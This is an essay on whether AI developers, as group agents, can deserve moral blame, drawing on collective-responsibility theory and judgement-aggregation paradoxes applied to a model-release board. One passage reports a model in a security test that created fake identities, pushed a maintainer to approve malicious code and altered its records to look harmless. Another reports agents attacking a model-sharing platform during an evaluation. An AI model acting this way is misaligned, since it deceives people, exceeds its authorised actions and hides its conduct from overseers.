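# Can AI Developers Be Moral Agents, or Only Targets of Incentives?

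## The question and the terms it needs

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system does harm, people say "the lab is to blame", meaning the company that built it. The sentence has the same form as "the driver is to blame", but a company is not a person, and it is unclear what the sentence attributes to it. Philosophers call this the problem of collective responsibility. They ask whether a group, as distinct from the people in it, can act, intend and deserve blame. The sociologist Max Weber argued in 1914 that groups cannot think or form intentions as groups, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Collective Responsibility* (2005). The usual examples since then have been nations, clubs and business corporations. AI companies are a newer case, and large groups of AI programs working together are newer still.

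### Four readings of one sentence

Someone who says that the lab is to blame may mean only that certain people in it are, such as the executive who set the release date and the engineers who skipped a test. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Christian List (2021) rejects a similar reading of "Microsoft intends to increase profits", on which it means that the managers, board members or shareholders intend this. As early as 1948, however, H. D. Lewis held that only individuals bear moral responsibility, and called collective responsibility "barbarous" because it blames some people for what others did. *Responsible AI and Its Stakeholders* (2020) takes a milder position, counting the companies that develop AI as groups of moral agents but not as moral agents themselves.

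Other speakers mean the sentence literally. They think the company itself did wrong and deserves blame beyond whatever its staff deserve. Ordinary speech gives them some support. *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021), which is about how people react to artificial agents, uses corporations as its comparison because people already treat them as able to act, intend and deserve blame. Some statements about groups are also hard to restate as statements about their members. The philosopher Peter French pointed to "disbanded" and "lost the football game", which can be true only of a collective. These examples are weak, though, since a team can lose a match without having a mind, and blame requires more than that. David Cooper added that a group survives changes in its membership, so its name doesn't refer to a fixed set of people. That is plainly true of a company. But Cooper also conceded that the habit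 of blaming groups might be misguided, and facts about how people talk can't rule that out.

The guilty company may also be a useful fiction. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, traces this idea to the philosopher Manuel Velasquez, who distinguished the intentions that a conscious mind literally has from "as-if" intentions. People ascribe as-if intentions to a company by analogy with a human being, or because an authority, typically the law, has declared that everyone must treat the company as though it had a mind. On this view, "the lab is to blame" is strictly speaking false, but there may still be good reasons to say it, for instance that public shame makes the lab's managers more careful.

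Finally, the sentence may express a rule about who pays. A regulator who calls a lab responsible for some damage may mean only that the lab should pay for it, even if nobody did anything wrong, because the lab has the money, can buy insurance and will take more care if carelessness is expensive. The incentive view, that companies do not deserve blame and should only be steered by costs and rewards, accepts this reading and rejects the literal one.

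These views differ when an inquiry clears every individual. Suppose a lab releases a model, the model does serious harm, and investigators find that each employee acted reasonably on what he or she knew. Someone who blamed the lab as shorthand for blaming its employees now has to withdraw the claim, but someone who meant it literally does not, since the company's own way of reaching decisions may have been at fault. Someone who considers the lab's blame a useful fiction will ask whether the fiction still does any good, and the rule about payment does not change. So two people can accept every finding of the inquiry and still disagree about whether the lab is to blame.

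### Thermostat, child, adult, company

Whether the literal reading can be true depends on what sort of thing a company is. An *intentional agent* is anything that represents its surroundings, has goals, and acts on both reasonably consistently. In List's example, he believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants tea, and goes to the kitchen.

A thermostat is at the very bottom of the scale of agency. It registers the room's temperature, has a target, and switches the heating on or off. One can say that it "believes" the room is too cold and "wants" it warmer. List (2026), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, accepts that this makes it a rudimentary agent of sorts, but he points out that a mechanical explanation accounts for its behavior just as well and is by some standards simpler. Saying that the thermostat chooses would credit it with more than it plausibly has.

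The test used here comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the "intentional stance", which means predicting what a thing will do by supposing that it has beliefs and desires. For Dennett, anything that yields rich and useful predictions when treated this way is an intentional system, and there is no further fact to find. List, who is more of a realist, regards successful prediction as evidence that the beliefs and goals exist, much as the success of physics is evidence that gravity exists. The disagreement matters for companies because Dennett's criterion can make agency seem to depend on the observer, and blame seems to need a more objective basis.

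A two-year-old who has watched a biscuit go into a tin is dragging a chair towards the cupboard. A parent can guess what comes next by supposing that she wants the biscuit and thinks it is up there, whereas an account of her nerves and muscles would not help. She is an intentional agent, but she cannot yet see her brother's ownership of the biscuit as a reason to leave it alone. If a parent scolds her, the scolding is training. The law draws a comparable line, as Fourie notes. Children have rights and duties, but they generally cannot make contracts or answer for their actions as adults can.

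A *moral agent* is an intentional agent that can grasp moral reasons and act on them, and so can deserve praise or blame. A typical adult is a moral agent because she can judge that taking a biscuit would be wrong, and that judgement can stop her. The definition requires both abilities, so a person who could recite every moral rule but was never moved by one would not meet it. Deserving blame for a particular act has further conditions, such as knowledge and control.

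A *group agent* is an organised collective that is itself an intentional agent, with judgements and goals that its own procedures produce. A company is the standard example. Its forecasts and accounts represent its situation, and it moves money and people to meet its targets. Economists routinely explain firms as single profit-maximising agents, and List remarks that a firm may fit the textbook picture of the self-interested maximiser better than any human being does. Most collections of people are not group agents. The pedestrians on a street, for example, have no collective goals. Even workers on strike, or villagers who together provide something the whole village can use, need not form a group agent, because what each of them wants can explain what happens. A company with internal quarrels is still a group agent as long as outsiders can make sense of its conduct only by treating it as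 one agent.

All this makes the company, at best, comparable to the child. It may have a picture of the world and pursue its goals with great skill, yet be unable to respond to moral reasons. Its legal status does not make it a moral agent. In Fourie's classification, the corporation is a conventional example of a legal agent because it owns property, enters contracts and can sue in its own name, but the moral agency of such bodies remains contested. An AI lab could therefore fully qualify as a group agent and still not deserve blame.

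### Causing a harm, deserving blame, having to pay

The word "responsible" is ambiguous among three relations to a harm. *Causal responsibility* is having brought the harm about. *Blameworthiness* is deserving blame for a wrong. *Liability* is a legal duty to pay or undergo punishment, and it can exist without moral fault.

Suppose an inspector at a brake factory approves a batch without testing it in order to get home early. Months later, a pair of those brakes fails on a delivery van, and the van crashes into a shop. The driver was going slowly and had checked everything a driver can check. Local law makes a vehicle's owner pay for any damage it does, regardless of fault. The driver has caused the damage but deserves no blame, the owner has to pay despite having maintained the van properly, and the inspector deserves the blame but may never have to pay.

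By "moral responsibility", philosophers usually mean causal responsibility and blameworthiness together, as Smiley observes of writers on collective responsibility in *From Moral Agency to Collective Wrongs*. The inspector is responsible in this sense because his signature helped cause the crash and he was at fault. Moral responsibility of this kind can be a ground for making someone pay, but the law sometimes requires payment without it. Under strict liability, which List notes is already used in the food industry, a business pays for the harm it does even if nobody can establish fault, negligence or intention. List suggests the same arrangement for the owners and operators of AI systems where the systems cannot realistically bear responsibility themselves.

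People also use "responsible" in a forward-looking way, to say who should repair a harm and keep it from happening again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a separate notion that leaves blame aside, and one possible basis for it is who is most capable of helping. A lab may well be the only body able to withdraw or retrain a faulty model, which is a good reason to demand that it act but not evidence of guilt. Similarly, a court order against a lab under a strict-liability rule doesn't settle whether the lab is literally to blame.

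### Labs, AI agents and alignment

An *AI developer*, or lab, is a company that trains and deploys advanced AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The term refers here to the organisation, not its staff. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines it more broadly, as any organisation that designs, builds or adapts AI models or systems, which would include a small firm adjusting someone else's model. This report uses the narrower sense because it picks out the companies whose decisions and promises are in dispute. A *model* is a computer program that turns inputs such as questions into outputs such as text, and that has usually learned to do so from data.

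An *AI agent* is an AI model set to pursue a task over many steps, using tools and often messaging other agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) mentions agents creating files, taking actions on the web and delegating work to other agents, all with little or no human oversight. Some steps can have little to do with the task. Fourie recounts a disclosure by the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, which tests unreleased models for dangerous capabilities. During a cyber-security test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 model researched the human maintainers of some code, created several fake identities, tried to talk one maintainer into approving malicious code and, when challenged, altered its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

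Engineers use the word "agent" for a way of deploying a model, and the label does not show that the program is an intentional agent in the philosophical sense. List thinks there are good reasons to regard many AI systems as intentional agents, and leaves open whether future ones might become moral agents. *Responsible AI and Its Stakeholders* denied in 2020 that AI is a moral agent, but granted that people might blame it anyway for harm it had caused. Several AI agents that interact and adapt to one another are usually called a multi-agent system, and whether such a system is ever a group agent is a separate question.

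*Alignment* is the degree to which an AI system behaves as its developers' specification or sound values require. A specification defines the behaviour the developers want. If the specification is bad, a model may follow it exactly and still act against sound values. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* refers to human intentions, values or norms, which may be those of developers, users, a particular community or society as a whole, so a claim that a system is aligned is incomplete unless it specifies what the system is aligned with.

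A system can be aligned in the behavioural sense without being a moral agent. A thermostat that keeps a room at the set temperature does exactly what it was designed to do, but it deserves no praise for that. The same distinction applies to companies. One firm may keep its waste out of the river because the fines are high, and another because it recognises a duty to the people downstream. An observer could not tell them apart by their behaviour until the fines were repealed.

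### What hangs on the answer

Many of the safety promises that AI labs make are conditional. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes safety frameworks, typically built from if-then commitments, in which a developer specifies the protective measures it will take once its systems reach set thresholds. A lab may well have to act on such a promise when it has an expensive, very capable model ready for sale and a competitor close behind. If the lab responds only to incentives, outsiders can rely on the promise only as far as keeping it serves the lab's interests, and they would do better to study the penalties for breaking it than its wording. If the lab is a moral agent, having made the promise can itself motivate the lab to keep it. Trusting a lab, as opposed to predicting its behavior from its incentives, assumes that it can keep a promise for reasons other than self-interest.

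A chief executive's sincerity is not enough to make a lab a moral agent, because executives leave and boards can overrule them. Moral agency would not make a lab trustworthy, since many moral agents break their word. It would only mean that a lab is the kind of thing to which trust can apply.

The difficulty with AI agents is that a system of them may do something that nobody assigned to any of its members. In July 2026, for instance, OpenAI agents undergoing a cyber-security evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Fourie, writing in August 2026 about security incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported, observed that nobody had attributed the systems' unauthorised actions to any particular agent, whether the company as a collective or the individual developers who had set up the tests. If a system of AI agents can be a group agent, the actions could also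 be attributed to it, and investigators can sensibly ask what the system as a whole was trying to achieve. Otherwise that question has no answer, and they have to work from the separate agents, the channels between them and the people who connected them.

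## How a group can reach a judgement its members reject

Suppose an AI lab lets a board of three people, Anna, Boris and Clara, decide whether to release each new model. The lab's policy is to release a model if and only if its dangerous capabilities are below a set threshold and its safeguards against misuse are adequate. The members have all read the same test reports but disagree about them.

| | Capabilities below threshold? | Safeguards adequate? | Release? |
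|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Boris | Yes | No | No |
| Clara | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member's answers are consistent. Boris distrusts the safeguards, Clara thinks the model is too capable, and under the policy either worry is enough to oppose release. But the board's answers, in the bottom row, contradict the policy of releasing any model that meets both requirements. By two votes to one on each question, the board holds that the capabilities are low enough, that the safeguards are adequate, and that the lab should withhold the model. This can happen because the majorities consist of different people. Anna and Boris judge the capabilities low enough, Anna and Clara judge the safeguards adequate, and only Anna thinks the model meets both requirements.

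The problem gets worse if the policy also requires the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could copy) to be secure.

| | Capabilities below threshold? | Safeguards adequate? | Weights secure? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Boris | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Clara | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Now every requirement passes by two to one, even though all three members oppose release. If the board goes by its votes on the requirements, the lab will release the model.

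The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described this pattern in courts in 1986. In the standard example, three judges must decide whether a valid contract existed and whether the defendant broke it. The doctrinal paradox is the legal puzzle of whether the court should follow the judges' votes on those issues or their votes on the verdict. The *discursive dilemma* is the more general problem that a group voting on several connected questions can end up with inconsistent views even though every member is consistent. Mongin (2012) insists on distinguishing the two.

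Philip Pettit explains in *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003) that the dilemma can arise with three or more people and two or more premises. It can also run in the opposite direction. In another of his court cases, a defendant gets a retrial if the evidence was inadmissible or the confession was forced. One judge accepts only the first ground, another accepts only the second, and the third accepts neither. Two of the three judges then favour a retrial, but two of the three reject each ground for it. A lab that withdraws models on any one of several grounds could face the same problem.

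### The impossibility theorem

*Judgement aggregation* means turning members' yes-or-no judgements on connected questions into one set of group judgements. Majority voting is one of many ways to do this. In *Aggregating sets of judgments* (2002), the philosophers List and Pettit proved that none of them satisfies all of the following conditions.

- *Universal domain*: the procedure gives a result for every combination of views that members might bring, as long as each member's own views are complete and logically coherent.
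- *Anonymity*: it makes no difference who holds which views. If Anna and Boris swapped all their opinions, the result would stay the same.
- *Systematicity*: the group's answer to a question depends only on the members' answers to that question, and in the same way for every question. The board may not decide about capabilities by majority and about safeguards by unanimity.
- *Rational output*: the group's judgements are complete (for every proposition, it accepts either the proposition or its negation), consistent (it never accepts both) and deductively closed (it accepts whatever follows from what it already accepts).

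The theorem applies to any group of two or more people who judge at least two separate propositions, P and Q, as well as "P and Q" and its negation. For the board with two requirements, P is that the capabilities are below the threshold and Q is that the safeguards are adequate. Under the policy, accepting "P and Q" means favouring release.

The votes of that board are enough to prove the theorem for three people. Anonymity and systematicity mean that whether the group accepts a proposition can depend only on how many members accept it. Two members accept P, two accept Q, and two (Boris and Clara) accept the negation of "P and Q". Since these three propositions have equal support, the group must accept all three or none. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept "P and Q", because it has not accepted the negation. But "P and Q"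 entails P, so the group would also have to accept P, which it has not done.

For larger boards with an odd number of members, List and Pettit add members in pairs, one who accepts both P and Q and one who rejects both, which keeps the three counts equal. For boards with an even number, they have half the members accept "P and Q" and the other half accept its negation.

The argument does not depend on majority voting. A two-thirds or unanimity rule also fails, although it may fail in a different way. Under a unanimity rule, for example, the two-requirement board has no view on anything, instead of contradicting itself as it does under majority voting.

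The theorem does not establish how often contradictions occur. Three people can answer the two questions about capabilities and safeguards in 64 ways, and majority voting produces a contradiction in only six of them, when one member accepts both requirements and each of the others rejects a different one. A lab might accept that risk, but it cannot know in advance how its board members will answer, and the contradictions all occur when the board is split, which is when it most needs a reliable procedure.

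### Ways out and what they cost

Real groups make decisions all the time, so they must be giving up at least one of the conditions. List and Pettit concede that systematicity is demanding, and it is probably the easiest to give up.

Under the *premise-based procedure*, the board votes only on the requirements, and the policy then determines whether to release the model. In both of the cases above, the board releases it. This procedure gives up systematicity, because the board doesn't vote on release itself. Szigeti (2014), in *Are Individualist Accounts of Collective Responsibility Morally Deficient?*, collects the arguments in its favour. Under most circumstances it is better at reaching the truth, it makes the group's reasons public so that others can contest them, and it helps a group stay consistent over time, since earlier decisions can serve as premises for later ones.

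The premise-based procedure is awkward for a safety board because it is more permissive than a direct vote, which a lab that adopts it may not intend. When a policy sets several requirements that must all hold, any majority for release is also a majority for each requirement. The procedure therefore allows every release that a direct vote would allow, and some that it would block. Members can also vote tactically. In the two-requirement case, Boris can stop the release by pretending to doubt the capability tests as well. Someone also has to decide which questions are the premises. A member who is convinced that the model is unsafe may distrust one of the favourable test reports for that reason, using a judgement about release as a premise for judging the report.

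The *conclusion-based procedure* is a single vote on release. The board refuses release by two to one in the first case and unanimously in the second. Szigeti notes that this method may be less open to tactical voting, and that it suits people who have a firm view of the whole question but not of every part. The method is incomplete, because it leaves the board as a body with no view on capabilities, safeguards or security. The board therefore cannot tell the engineers what to fix, and if it voted on each requirement, it would conclude that nothing is wrong. In *Collectivizing Public Reason*, Moen treats this failure to give a reason as the central problem for groups that owe the public an explanation, and defends a deliberative procedure partly because it gives members an incentive to share what they know.

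A *distance-based procedure* finds a compromise by comparing every consistent position the board could take with each member's views. It counts the questions on which they differ and selects the position with the smallest total across members. For the board with two requirements, the count is as follows.

| Possible position of the board | Differences from Anna | Differences from Boris | Differences from Clara | Total |
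|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both requirements met, release | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Only capabilities acceptable, no release | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Only safeguards adequate, no release | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Neither requirement met, no release | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The result is a three-way tie between the members' own positions, so the board needs a tie-breaker. The method does better with three requirements. Each member's own position then has a total of 4, against 6 for release, so the board refuses release but still cannot say which requirement the model failed. The result also depends on which disagreements the board counts. If the two-requirement board counts only disagreements about the requirements, the totals become 2 for the position that favours release and at least 3 for every other, so the board releases the model. The method also gives up systematicity, because the board's answer on safeguards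 depends on what members think about other questions.

A board can keep systematicity if it drops one of the other conditions, such as universal domain. List proved in 2001 that majority voting gives consistent judgements for an odd number of members if they can be arranged in a single line so that, on every question, everyone who says yes is on one side and everyone who says no is on the other. The person in the middle then agrees with the majority on every question, and because her views are consistent, so are the group's. A board whose members differed only in how cautious they were would fit this pattern. Anna, Boris and Clara cannot form such a line, because in the two-requirement case each of them is alone on one question and would have to stand at an end, and a line has only two ends. No lab can guarantee that its board members' views will always allow such a line.

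Giving up anonymity means letting one person settle the matter, perhaps only when the votes conflict. According to List and Pettit, the directors of many corporate bodies implicitly have this authority, though shareholders can revolt. This resolves the conflict, but if the chief executive always decides, the lab has no judgement separate from the chief executive's to explain.

A board can also give up completeness by requiring very large majorities. If there are *k* questions and the group accepts a proposition only when more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of its members do, its judgements will never conflict. Fewer than 1/*k* of the members reject any given accepted proposition, so the dissenters cannot add up to the whole group, and at least one member must agree with everything the group has accepted. The two-requirement case has three questions, so acceptance takes more than two-thirds of the members,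 which on a board of three means all of them. Anna, Boris and Clara do not all agree on any of the questions, so their board would reach no judgement.

### What determines the board's view

List and Pettit think we can also learn something about what groups are from these results. When the board with three requirements uses the premise-based procedure, it decides to release even though all three members oppose release. If the members instead all thought that the safeguards were inadequate and everything else was in order, they would still all oppose release, but the board would refuse. The members' opinions about release are the same in both cases but the board's decision is different, so those opinions cannot determine the decision.

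The members' opinions, taken together, do determine the board's verdict. Given the procedure, their answers to the questions about the requirements allow only one verdict, which cannot change unless somebody changes an answer. Philosophers say that the group's attitudes *supervene* on the members' attitudes, meaning that the group's attitudes cannot differ unless some member's attitudes do. In *Group Agency and Supervenience*, List and Pettit argue that for a rational group this dependence must be "setwise" and not "proposition-wise". The group's judgement on a question depends on the members' whole sets of judgements, not just their judgements on that question. They present this as a way to take group agency seriously without making it mysterious, since it requires no extra force or substance.

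The dependence is harder to trace when a group makes its decisions over several months. List and Pettit's example is a political party that promises lower taxes in January and more defence spending in June, then has to vote in September on cuts elsewhere. A lab could easily end up in the same position. Its board might resolve in January, by two to one, to launch a model by December, and in June, again by two to one, never to launch without outside testing. In September it has to decide whether to pay for the tests. The earlier resolutions together require it to pay, but Boris sees no need for outside testing and Clara doesn't want a launch this year, so both would vote no. To stay consistent, the board must either overrule the present majority or take back an earlier resolution.

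In *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit concluded from such cases that a rational group has to develop "a mind of its own". The tables alone cannot support that much bigger claim. A ten-line computer script could collect answers from three strangers, apply the premise-based rule and return "release" against the wishes of all three. Nobody would think that the strangers and the script had formed an agent. The September decision is better evidence because the board has to notice a conflict between its commitments and deal with it, much like a person who has made two promises and cannot keep both.

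Flanagan (2017), in *What do aggregation results really reveal about group agency?*, discusses a procedure of List and Pettit's that is meant to capture how a group reflects on its own judgements. The group takes provisional straw votes, checks them for consistency and, if they conflict, votes on which judgement to revise. But Flanagan points out that in courts, where the paradox was first identified, judges take no further vote on which judgement to give up when their majorities conflict. So the procedure shows that a group could reflect on its own judgements, but whether a given group does so is an empirical question. For a lab's board, one would have to check the minutes.

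### The reply that individuals do all the work

Reductionists accept the arithmetic but deny that it introduces a new agent. People wrote the release policy and chose the voting rule, and Anna, Boris and Clara cast the votes. On this view, "the board judged that the model was fit for release" is shorthand for what those people did.

Kirk Ludwig's "deflationary account" in *Do corporations have minds of their own?* (2017) starts from the roles that people occupy in an institution. A role such as board member exists because people collectively accept it, and it functions only through the intentional actions of whoever holds it. This explains how a corporation can outlast its whole staff without supposing that the corporation has thoughts, because the roles remain and new people fill them.

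Although Szigeti defends individualism, he does not hold the people who chose the voting rule responsible for its odd results. In his example, a university committee must decide whether a candidate deserves tenure for her research, teaching and service, and the votes match those of the three-requirement board. If the committee votes on the three criteria and grants tenure, a rival can object that no member thought the candidate deserved it. If it votes directly on tenure and refuses it, the candidate can object that a majority found her good enough on every criterion. Since every available rule is open to some such complaint, Szigeti concludes that neither the committee nor the people who chose its rule did anything wrong. He attributes the odd results to the nature of judgement aggregation.

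Szigeti adds that one or more individuals adopted the procedure, so a defender of group agency cannot count its adoption as something the group did. This seems right about a group's first procedure. It is less convincing when a board later uses its existing rules to amend them, because the amendment is then as much the board's doing as any release decision. People don't choose the habits of thought they start life with either, yet their judgements are still their own. In another paper, *Why Change the Subject?* (2014), Szigeti accepts that outsiders can assess a group's attitudes as rational or irrational, and that rationality in the group need not come from rationality in its members. He denies only that this makes the group an agent with knowledge and beliefs. This leaves a fairly narrow disagreement, since both sides accept that the group-level pattern exists.

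In the most sweeping attack, *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, Spiegel (2026) argues that groups consist only of individuals who have coordinated their intentions, and that no group agent exists beyond them. She draws on the psychologist Michael Tomasello, who explains human morality as a form of cooperation that evolved among interdependent individuals. She makes several points against List and Pettit, some better than others.

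One objection is that talk of supervenience adds nothing to the mathematics. An aggregation procedure maps inputs to outputs, and when no procedure meets every condition, the sensible response is to relax the conditions or admit that the people have failed to form a group. List and Pettit instead assume that a group agent exists and then describe the gap between its views and its members' views as its autonomy. This is a fair criticism of the step from the theorem to a group mind, because the theorem is about what procedures can do and would hold even if there were no group agents.

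Spiegel also says that members of real groups assent to the group's output, openly or tacitly, so the group's position is theirs after all. But members can accept a decision as binding without agreeing with it. Anna may go along with the release because she respects the procedure, while still believing the model is too dangerous.

List and Pettit infer that facts about groups do not readily reduce to facts about individuals, because a group must often believe what few of its members personally believe. *How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012) sharpens the objection by arguing that this inference is invalid, since the group's belief may depend on some weaker attitude that the members have to the same proposition. For the release board, this might be their willingness to let "release" stand as the board's position. If so, the members' attitudes to release determine the board's. A defender can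 answer that this gets the order of explanation wrong in the three-requirement case. The members let "release" stand because the procedure has produced it, and they would have let "no release" stand just as readily, so their willingness explains why the decision stands but not why the board decided as it did.

Flanagan accepts the importance of the impossibility results, which show that a group's intentions cannot always be both rational and derived from the members' attitudes by a fixed rule. List and Pettit hold on to rationality and conclude that some group intentions do not follow from any such rule. Their conclusion assumes that outsiders can tell what a group intends without relying on a rule, and Flanagan thinks they cannot. A person can report her own intentions, so others can learn them without inspecting her neurons, but a group has no first-person testimony to offer. Even a lab's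 official statement counts as the lab's own only because some rule authorises the speaker. Flanagan therefore concludes that group intentions do follow from members' attitudes by rule, and that some of them are irrational.

The release board fits his picture better than a strongly anti-reductionist one. Its verdict may contradict every member's opinion, but anyone who has the votes and the rule can calculate it in seconds. The board shows that a group's view can differ from its members' views on the same question, but not that a group can hold a view nobody could derive from facts about individuals. In passages that Spiegel quotes, List and Pettit describe their case for group autonomy as "epistemological", meaning that it rests on the difficulty of working out a group's attitudes from its members' attitudes. This is easy with three people but much harder with a company of several thousand,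 where staff come and go and old decisions constrain new ones.

Defenders mainly answer that a group's dependence on individuals does not show that the individuals are the agents. In *Group Responsibility*, List (2019) compares a group's actions with a person's. When someone throws a ball, the throw depends on their cerebellum and muscles, but neither of these threw the ball. He argues that this would remain true even if another agent took over the cerebellum's work. Similarly, the board's members contribute to its decisions without being the ones who decide.

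Spiegel replies that the comparison assumes what it should prove. There is independent evidence that minds exist, so a theory of mind and brain has something to explain, but the existence of group minds is the point in dispute. She is right that the comparison cannot establish that group agents exist, but it is enough to rebut the narrower argument that, because every group decision depends on individual actions, it must be an individual decision or a sum of them.

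List instead argues that group agents exist because social scientists need to treat firms and states as agents to explain what they do. Spiegel regards such explanations as convenient shorthand. She points out that the laws of heat are simpler than the statistical mechanics of particles and yet reduce to it completely, and she sees no reason in principle why AI-assisted research could not describe collective behaviour more and more in terms of individuals. But this example does not fully support her conclusion. The temperature of a gas reduces to the motion of its particles, and gases still have temperatures. Similarly, a successful reduction of the board to its members would show that the board is nothing beyond them, but it would not show that the board does not exist or made no decision.

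Such a reduction would also have to include more than the people. In a 1970 passage that List quotes, the philosopher Virginia Held argued that an organised group is not equivalent to the sum of its members, because a description of it has to include the method by which they decide. So in the three-requirement case, an employee who wants to stop the release gains nothing by persuading Anna, Boris and Clara that it would be wrong, since they already think so. She has to change one member's mind about a requirement that member now accepts, or get the lab to change the rule.

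## What a group needs before it can hold values and deserve blame

A board that votes on test reports forms judgements about facts, such as whether a model's safeguards work. To be a candidate for blame, the board, or the company behind it, would also have to care whether its decisions hurt people, or at least have something that plays the same role as caring.

A company holds a value if it has a commitment, built into its policies and procedures, that guides its choices, survives changes of staff and can outweigh its other aims. A sentence in an annual report does not meet any of these conditions by itself. *Corporate Crocodile Tears* (Björnsson and Hess, 2017) uses the example of Acme, a fictional manufacturer of industrial chemicals that aims to be profitable and environmentally responsible. If Acme's engineers must assess how every design would affect the river beside the plant, and managers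 send back the designs that fail, the commitment guides choices. If they still do this after the founder who cared about the river has retired, the commitment has survived a change of staff.

The test of outweighing other aims is harder to apply. Björnsson and Hess would not be surprised if Acme weakened its commitment once the clean version of the new line proved extremely expensive. This would not show that Acme never held the value, since people also abandon values when keeping them becomes too hard. But if Acme gives up protecting the river whenever doing so costs anything at all, then profit is the only thing it values.

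But Acme's motives need not be pure. *Corporate Moral Credit* allows that a company's motives can deserve credit even if it also cares about its profits and competitive position. According to *Corporate Sincerity*, a company is sincere in expressing a value if that value, as it functions within the company, guides what the company says or does. The way Acme buys solvents and approves designs is therefore much better evidence of its sincerity than the private feelings of whoever wrote the press release.

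### Whose value it is

In 1979, Peter French gave the classic argument that such a value can belong to the company itself rather than to its founder, directors or managers. On his account, every corporation has an internal decision structure, made up of a chart of who may decide what and rules, usually found in company policy, for recognising when a decision is the company's own. If a purchasing manager signs a contract within her authority and in line with policy, it is true both that she signed a piece of paper and that the company bought solvent. She may sign because she wants to go home, while the company buys because it needs solvent for the new line. If she signs a contract in breach of policy to enrich her brother, the policy supplies no company reason for what she did. French originally concluded that companies are moral persons with the same standing as human beings, but he later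 gave up that view, as Leffler notes in *Zombies Incorporated*.

An organisation chart is often a poor guide to how a company decides, because people settle things informally and ignore procedures that slow them down. Björnsson and Hess therefore allow that a company's commitments can arise in many ways. The board may vote for one, or staff may gradually change their habits without anyone intending to change the company. A commitment may also result from a misunderstanding, or from somebody abusing the system. They count a commitment as the company's own as long as it is in a position to govern what the company does. They also point out that subordinates usually prepare the proposals a board votes on, so a board of committed environmentalists may approve a polluting plan because the cleaner options never reached it.

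Kendy Hess describes the result as the company's own "rational point of view", a term she takes from the philosopher Carol Rovane. It consists of the company's commitments about what is true, what matters and what to do. These commitments have to be consistent enough for someone to reason from them. Some concern the company itself, such as its abilities and relations with others, and give it something like a first-person perspective. When Acme's directors discuss steel additives, they ask what Acme should do given its aims. Directors who privately care a great deal about the river could vote to drop the environmental commitment because it conflicts with aims that are more central to Acme.

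This is in some ways a better argument for the separateness of companies than the voting paradoxes, because it does not depend on an unusual split of opinion. Most people who have worked in a large organisation have carried out a policy they disliked. A sceptic can reply that novelists also reason from the point of view of their characters, who do not exist. But a character's aims affect the world outside the novel only if a reader acts on them, whereas Acme's aims determine what its plant produces and what its staff must do, even staff who have never thought about those aims.

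### Three conditions and one decision

Holding a value is not enough to make a company blameworthy for a particular act. In *Group Agency*, List and Pettit give three conditions that any agent, human or corporate, must meet to be fit to be held responsible for a choice.

- The agent faces a morally significant choice, meaning one in which it could do something good or bad, right or wrong.
- It has the understanding and the access to evidence that it needs to judge the options morally.
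- It has the control that it needs to choose between them.

List later reformulated these conditions as moral agency, relevant information and free choice. A person who could not have found out what her choice would lead to, or who had no control over it, is not fully responsible. List treats the three conditions as sufficient, so a company that meets them does not also need a body or feelings.

In Björnsson and Hess's story, Acme's new line contaminates the river. The design leaves out safety measures that would have prevented this, and Acme's records suggest that the line has been using more solvent than it should. The decision to run the line without those measures is the one to examine.

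This choice was morally significant because a polluted river harms the people who depend on it. Acme also had access to the evidence, since the design and the records were its own. List thinks companies generally have little trouble getting such evidence, because they are at least as well placed as any individual to find out what their actions will do.

Whether Acme could judge the options morally depends on how it is organised. It needs employees, committees or outside consultants whose job is to ask whether a design is acceptable, a standard for them to apply, and a way for their answer to reach someone who can stop production. If the engineers' warnings go to a department that can only file them, Acme has the information but cannot act on it. List sees no reason why companies could not have suitable procedures, but says whether a particular company has them depends entirely on how it is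 set up. He suggests that the law could require powerful organisations to show that they meet the conditions for responsibility before they are licensed to operate.

Control is the most puzzling condition. Acme had alternatives, since it could have fitted the safety measures or delayed the launch. But Acme can act only through people, and an operator opened the valve. If the operator controlled the valve, it is not obvious what was left for Acme to control.

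List and Pettit answer by comparing the case to a sealed flask that breaks when the water inside it boils. One particular molecule hit the glass where it cracked, but because the water was boiling, some molecule was almost certain to do so. The molecule and the boiling both help to cause the break, at different levels. In the same way, the operator opened the valve, but Acme's decision to run the line meant that somebody would. If she had been ill, the shift manager would have called in another operator.

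In his own later account, List ties control to the *difference-maker*, the cause whose absence would have changed the outcome. The river would still have been polluted with a different operator, but not if Acme had decided differently. He thinks individuals' intentions make the same kind of difference to what they do.

Both accounts limit a company's control to what it reliably brings about. If an operator empties a drum into the river one night out of spite, breaking a rule that Acme enforces, her act is more like a person's muscle spasm than something Acme chose. But if the managers had known for years that operators did this and had tolerated it, the dumping would be within Acme's control, because Acme could have stopped it.

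### Only people act

The comparison with the flask has an obvious weakness, because the operator could have refused to open the valve, while molecules have no choice about hitting the glass. Manuel Velasquez based his case against corporate responsibility on this sort of difference. He argued in 1983 that moral responsibility for an act belongs to whoever forms the intention and carries it out through bodily movements under their direct control. A company has no body, and its employees control their own movements, so on his view the responsibility belongs to them and not to the company.

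Björnsson and Hess reply with a comparison similar to List's example of the thrown ball. They argue that a person is in control as long as her own commitments largely shape what happens in her body, and that Acme controls its employees' contributions in the same sense, because its commitments shape what they do at work. This does not fully answer Velasquez, because employees, unlike nerve cells, are agents who can refuse on moral grounds.

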